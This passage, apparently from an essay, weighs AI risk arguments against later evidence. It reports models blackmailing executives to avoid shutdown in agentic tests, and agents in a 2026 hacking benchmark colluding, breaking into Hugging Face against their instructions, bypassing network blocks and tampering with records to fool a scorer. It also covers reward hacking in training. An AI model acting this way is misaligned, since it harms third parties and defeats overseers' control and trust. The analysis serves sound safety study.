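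Finally, we should check who found the new reason and what they were hoping for. Carlsmith says that the people he talks to most about AI risk are heavily selected for being worried about it, so their agreement is weaker evidence than their numbers suggest. Nielsen's argument passes this test better than most. He claims that much of the well-intentioned work on giving AI the right goals speeds up progress towards catastrophic capabilities, and people who were only looking for a new reason to do that work would be unlikely to choose an argument against it.

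## Which AI risk arguments has later evidence borne out?

Until 2025, people who argued about AI risk had to rely mostly on theory and simple programs, such as the agent that put a bucket over its head. They now have tests of far more capable systems and a detailed record of a real break-in.

This evidence bears on three separate claims. The disobedience claim is that AI systems will sometimes break instructions they understand. The motive claim is that they will do so for the reasons given in the early arguments, that their goals differ from ours and that power helps with almost any goal. The catastrophe claim is that this will end in human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Someone could accept the disobedience claim and still think the causes are ordinary and the danger small.

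### Tests with made-up companies

In June 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published tests of 16 leading models from several companies. The models worked as agents that could take actions such as sending emails. In one scenario, a model read a fictional company's email and learned that an executive was having an affair and was about to shut the model down. According to VentureBeat's *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate against executives*, leading models chose blackmail in 65% to 96% of runs when they faced both a threat of replacement and a conflict between their goal and the company's. Models also leaked defence blueprints and, in extreme scenarios, took actions that could have killed somebody.

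These rates are a poor guide to how often an AI at work would blackmail anyone. Fortune (2025) reported that the models normally refused harmful requests and that Anthropic had deliberately limited their choices. The researchers argued that similar results across companies suggested "a more fundamental risk" from AI agents. The similarity makes it unlikely that one company's training was to blame. But all 16 models faced the same kind of scenario, so anything in it that encouraged blackmail would have affected every model.

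If the experimenter gave the AI its goal, the result supports the idea that an AI with a goal may break rules to achieve it. The result is not evidence that training gives AIs dangerous goals of their own, which the classic argument also depends on.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) compares research on scheming to earlier attempts to teach apes language. It objects that researchers describe models as having beliefs, preferences and goals when their results don't justify it. One of its examples is "Language models often know when they are being evaluated", which showed models records of conversations and asked whether each came from an evaluation. The models did better than chance. So a model can often recognize an evaluation when asked, but it may never consider the question otherwise. This criticism counts much more against the claim about motives than the claim about disobedience, because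 we don't need to decide whether a model wanted anything to see that it sent a blackmail email.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The best evidence came by accident in July 2026, while OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability with a benchmark called ExploitGym. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each of which had to break into a practice program using one particular flaw. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure what the models could do, and it intended the agents to work separately and without the internet.

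Two researchers from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research later examined the records at OpenAI's offices. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents found a way to contact one another and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents ran code on Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private collections of code.

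The agents' written reasoning leaves little doubt that they knew the attack was off limits. Their instructions allowed only the specified flaw. Many wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and some asked whether it was ethical. One noted that it was out of scope, then wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined in.

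One agent, however, called the attack malicious and stayed out. Another vetoed a plan to email a stranger asking for access to a dataset, because this would mean manipulating a person. The agent that had suggested the email then dropped the idea. But the investigators found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human to what was going on, and none that tried.

Four weeks before the investigators published, Fortune (2026) reported that the AI "didn't know it was hacking", a claim the transcripts refute. It also quoted a Hugging Face employee, Adrien Carreira, who said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". His remark still seems fair, since at least one agent held back from deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines.

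The investigation had serious limits. OpenAI set the dates it covered and could remove confidential material, and the investigators had agreed with OpenAI to answer only seven questions. One reader, commenting on the forum copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, wanted investigators to have the access and independence of the US agency that investigates air crashes. The team had six days on site and about 1,300 transcripts, most of them far too long to read. It left much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. The investigators admit they can't rule out that the model misled them.

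These are good reasons to doubt the details, particularly about motives. They hardly affect the claim that the agents disobeyed, because OpenAI concedes the main facts. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the agents' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks", and a company has no obvious reason to exaggerate its own agents' misbehaviour.

### Why they did it

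GPT-5.6 Sol also classified the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Each agent could have several reasons, and these were the main ones:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 | Fit with the early arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Learning how the test's scorer worked, or gaining access to it | 97 | Partial. It was useful for passing, but much narrower than power in general |
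| Finding solutions or other agents' records | 89 | Partial, for the same reason |
| Gaining login details or shared computing infrastructure | 66 | Good. These help with many goals |
| Exploring in case something turned up | 44 | Unclear |
| Carrying out another agent's assignment | 25 | Poor |
| Helping other agents | 21 | Poor |

The investigators had no time to check these labels carefully, and a model's written reasoning does not always give the real cause of its behaviour. But OpenAI also counted which tasks the agents discussed on the message board, and this evidence doesn't depend on what they wrote about their motives. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, and some of these are probably impossible. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as any other. The agents that cheated were therefore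 mostly the ones that couldn't succeed honestly.

Wijk and colleagues judged that about 60% of the 100 agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn about the scorer, while about 30% mainly wanted solutions or other agents' records. The agents already had a way to work out the correct answers, but they believed the scorer would read their records and fail them for getting the answers the wrong way, and they hoped to find clues about how to fool it. OpenAI ran no such check, and the agents could have got full marks by handing in their answers.

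Much of this fits the early arguments. Bostrom expected AIs to seek resources, and two thirds of these agents showed an interest in infrastructure or login details, often without a clear plan for using them. A reader's comment on an article from the blog Planned Obsolescence suggests a simpler explanation than malice. The system may have been trying very hard to complete its task, and hiding information or influencing the evaluator became useful ways to do that. This explanation is the instrumental convergence thesis applied to a small goal.

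The agents' attitude to their own survival fits the thesis less well. Bostrom also expected many AIs to try to survive, yet several agents volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own runs so that others could learn from the results. Another agent told one volunteer to go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath". Many of these volunteers thought the scorer would fail them anyway, so they had little to lose. Their behavior is consistent with the thesis if they had a goal that mattered more to them than survival, but then we can't use the thesis to predict whether an AI will resist being switched off unless we know what it wants.

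Ngo's four premises also don't mention agents recruiting one another. OpenAI thinks this behavior came from training its models to cooperate through an official tool, which in rare cases also taught them to cooperate through improvised channels.

### Where the goal came from

OpenAI's account of the training supports a modest version of the classic argument's premise about wrong goals. OpenAI rewards models for completing tasks, but its checks don't always detect how the models completed them. One agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but it gained access to the original, copied it and received the reward. OpenAI found that cheating became more common over the training runs behind the model that led the attack.

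But the July agents mostly pursued good marks, which is close to what their training had rewarded. Yudkowsky and Soares, reasoning from evolution, expect much stranger goals. The nearest thing in the record to an unintended goal is some agents' willingness to give up their own marks for the group.

OpenAI's evidence about the cause is also weaker than the evidence from an experiment would be, such as retraining the same model without rewarding the cheating to see whether the behaviour still appeared. The outside investigators could not study the training because it was beyond their scope. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants researchers to ask after such incidents whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour, and whether the developer's planned remedies would reliably fix the cause.

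OpenAI calls the break-in an "outlier scenario" that needed impossible tasks, models that kept working for a very long time, and messages from other agents. That combination may be rare, but similar behaviour had appeared earlier. On 8 May, during training on a spreadsheet task, an agent that couldn't open the files it needed tried to get round the block on internet access. Four days later, another agent left a note asking whether anyone had a file it was missing. Neither task had anything to do with hacking. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI concluded that the break-in was as much a failure of alignment (getting an AI's goals to match ours) as of security.

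The best evidence on the other side comes from an experiment after the incident. OpenAI gave models the instructions and software that its customers use, then measured how often they broke into systems outside their task during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold, which suggests that clear limits make a great difference. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that the models were determined to seize power.

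These were preliminary results from a company with a lot to gain from them. The number of agents also matters. If 700 agents attack under test conditions, a hundredfold reduction would still leave seven attacking. Those seven might never find one another, though, or achieve much if they did.

### Knowing what we want

The July agents could state the rules they were breaking. This is relevant to an older dispute about what the early arguments predicted. GPT-4, released by OpenAI in 2023, generally does what people mean and gives reasonable answers to moral questions. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett (2023) argues that this should have persuaded Yudkowsky, Soares and their colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) that alignment is easier than they had thought.

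Their usual reply is that they never expected AIs to misunderstand human values, only not to care about them. Yudkowsky answered Barnett that he had never, since 1996, thought it would be hard to get a superintelligence to model reality accurately. Barnett accepts this, but he thinks it leaves out a problem between understanding and caring, which is that an AI might understand our values without telling us honestly what it knows. If it can reliably tell us which outcomes are good, programmers could in principle use its judgements as the goal for a machine. According to Barnett, MIRI used to think it would be hard to get such judgements as well as to make an AI care, but GPT-4 already comes close to providing them.

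His historical evidence is good. In one of Yudkowsky's essays, a genie asked to get someone's mother out of a burning building throws her out of it. In a 2017 talk, Soares used the story of Mickey Mouse telling an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron, which it does until the room floods, and called it "pretty realistic" as fictional depictions of AI go. Soares said the first difficulty was that Mickey's instructions left out other things Mickey cared about. Both stories are partly about how hard it is to state what we want, so that difficulty was part of the argument. One of Yudkowsky's colleagues also conceded that neither of them had expected AI to become so good with language so early.

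How much GPT-4 should reassure you depends on how much of your worry came from the difficulty of specifying good goals. Suppose you gave a credence of 0.5 to AIs ending up with dangerous goals, with 0.2 for the case where people can't specify good goals and 0.3 for the case where they can't make an AI adopt them. If GPT-4 rules out the first cause entirely, your credence falls to 0.3/0.8, or about 0.38. Someone who had worried almost entirely about specifying goals should become much less worried.

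In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett also makes the stronger claim that it is more plausible that alignment generalises well than that GPT-4 only pretends to be ethical, although he adds that this doesn't prove smarter-than-human systems will be easy to align. The break-in is evidence against good generalisation, at least in models that OpenAI had trained to work persistently on long tasks. Many of the agents correctly identified the ethical problem and carried on. Defenders of MIRI explain such a gap between recognising a problem and acting on it by arguing that failed predictions correct an AI's false beliefs, but nothing corrects its bad preferences in the same way.

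One proposed reason AIs would disobey was that they would take instructions too literally, like a genie. Language models have made that look unlikely, yet AIs disobeyed anyway, much as the continents moved without the forces Wegener proposed. Barnett reads a MIRI essay about a genie that "knows but doesn't care" as a warning about an AI that understands what we meant and still pursues exactly the objective we gave it, which is closer to what happened. Soares had also asked why a system would go to extreme lengths to make sure a cauldron was full, and the July agents went to extreme lengths to pass a test. But in Soares's example Mickey forgot to mention the floor, whereas the agents' instructions ruled out what they did.

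### From a break-in to a catastrophe

In Planned Obsolescence, one of the investigators described the incident as "a major warning shot", speaking personally. The incident clearly matters, but it is weaker evidence for the catastrophe claim than for the disobedience claim, because we might well have seen an incident like this even if no catastrophe is coming.

If AI is on course for catastrophe, such an incident might have had a 90% chance of happening by now. If it isn't, the chance might still be 60%, because companies that test hacking skills with safeguards turned off are likely to have accidents either way. The likelihood ratio is then 1.5, which raises a credence of 5% to about 7% and a credence of 95% to about 97%. A reader who thought an incident like this had only a 10% chance in a safe world would get a ratio of 9, which raises 5% to about 32%. That reader would also need to check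 whether the 10% estimate was reasonable.

The incident only partly resembles the early predictions. The catastrophe claim is about AIs that people can't stop, but Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July, two days after the main attack began. OpenAI traced the attack to its own models a week later. The damage was far less than the trillion dollars in Carlsmith's argument, and most of the agents' larger plans for fooling the scorer failed.

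OpenAI's handling of the early signs is more worrying. Carlsmith expected smaller accidents to serve as warnings, and there were several. An internal team noticed agents exchanging messages in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged agents in an ExploitGym test, and the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed an internal service. OpenAI investigated, closed the gap it had found and restarted the tests on 7 July. The agents found another way out the next day. OpenAI admits that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. This supports Carlsmith's view that companies might go on using unsafe systems after accidents, though OpenAI has since announced extensive changes.

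The break-in does not make the earlier arguments any better. Counting the goals an AI could have was a poor way to estimate the chance of scheming in 2024 and still is, and the 2025 blackmail tests used scenarios that limited the models' choices. Someone who was 95% sure of catastrophe because of such arguments was overconfident, even if the new evidence should make everybody somewhat more worried now.

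### Marks for the sceptics

Imagine three people who dismissed AI risk in 2019. One said that an AI could not knowingly break its instructions, because machines only do what people tell them. Another said that the arguments had not established the danger yet. The last had no opinion about the danger but said that nobody should waste time studying it. The marks for credence, evidence, investigation and reopening come out very differently:

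| What the sceptic said | Credence | Evidence | Investigation | Reopening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It's impossible" | Very poor on disobedience, no mark yet on catastrophe | Poor. People can tell a machine one thing and train it to do another | Poor if it discouraged others from testing | Good only if the sceptic now admits the mistake |
| "It's not supported yet" | No mark unless the sceptic gave a probability | Excellent for 2019 | Good if the sceptic asked for tests | Good if the sceptic now accepts the disobedience claim |
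| "It's not worth studying" | No mark | No mark unless the sceptic had read the arguments | Poor | Good if the sceptic now supports some research |

If we take "impossible" to mean a probability of 0.01 that AI agents would knowingly break their instructions outside a staged test by late 2026, the first of these mistakes has a Brier penalty of about 0.98. A cautious sceptic who gave a probability of 0.3 has a penalty of 0.49.

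The objection "it's not supported yet" fits some of these claims better than others. In 2019, it was a reasonable thing to say about the disobedience, motive and catastrophe claims. By October 2026, it no longer fit the disobedience claim, and the motive claim had substantial but mixed support. It is still a fair thing to say about the catastrophe claim, as long as it isn't taken to mean that the claim is false.

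The sceptic who opposed all research was most wrong about investigation, because many useful tests were cheap and would have been informative whatever they found. The investigators of the July incident used about $400,000 in computing credits. Evidence that the agents had not understood what they were doing would have been nearly as valuable to OpenAI as what the investigators found, since it would have called for a different remedy. The sceptic's position was more reasonable when there were no capable systems to test and more research mostly meant more theory.

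### Predictions that would test the catastrophe claim

If the catastrophe claim is true, there may be nobody left to confirm it, and if it is false, a defender can always say that the catastrophe hasn't happened yet. But the argument for it also implies effects that should appear earlier, and its supporters could commit to predictions about them in advance.

At least 20% of the July agents showed an interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7% succeeded in small tests. Their stated aim was always to fool the automatic scorer. The investigators found only rare and weak signs of agents trying to hide from people, such as innocent descriptions of harmful changes to Hugging Face's code. If more capable AIs will be schemers, plans to deceive people should become more common as models improve.

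A pessimist could predict that, in the next investigation of similar size, more than 5% of transcripts will contain such plans. Suppose pessimists give this a 70% chance and optimists give it 10%. If it happens, the odds on the pessimists' view rise sevenfold, and a reader who began at 10% would end up at about 44%. If it doesn't, the odds fall to a third, and the same reader would end up at a little under 4%. The investigators would need a better way to read the transcripts than a model from the same company, because it might miss hidden plans or leave them out.

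If the agents cheated because training rewarded cheating, then removing impossible tasks and faulty rewards should steadily reduce it. If they cheated because of a goal that training can't remove, the cheating should return in forms that the developers' monitors miss. Both sides could also predict the rate of unauthorised break-ins on a fixed set of tests after OpenAI has changed its training.

A third would test how far agents will go. The July investigation did not cover whether the agents would have done something worse under different circumstances, and a few stopped short of emailing a stranger or deleting machines. Researchers could give agents increasingly harmful shortcuts in a sealed environment and record where they stop. People who expect a catastrophe should predict that more capable models will go further, even with the safeguards that customers get. They should also predict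 that later incidents will be harder to contain, even as security improves.

According to the subtitle of the investigator's article in Planned Obsolescence, this "might be the last" warning shot. Capable AIs might learn to avoid getting caught, but anyone who expects this should say so beforehand and specify how long a quiet period would have to last to count as good news. Otherwise they could treat both further incidents and a lack of incidents as confirming the danger, in which case neither would be evidence for it.

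Some defenders will answer that their argument is about superintelligence, so nothing weaker systems do can count against it. That is consistent, but then the attack on Hugging Face can't count in its favour either.
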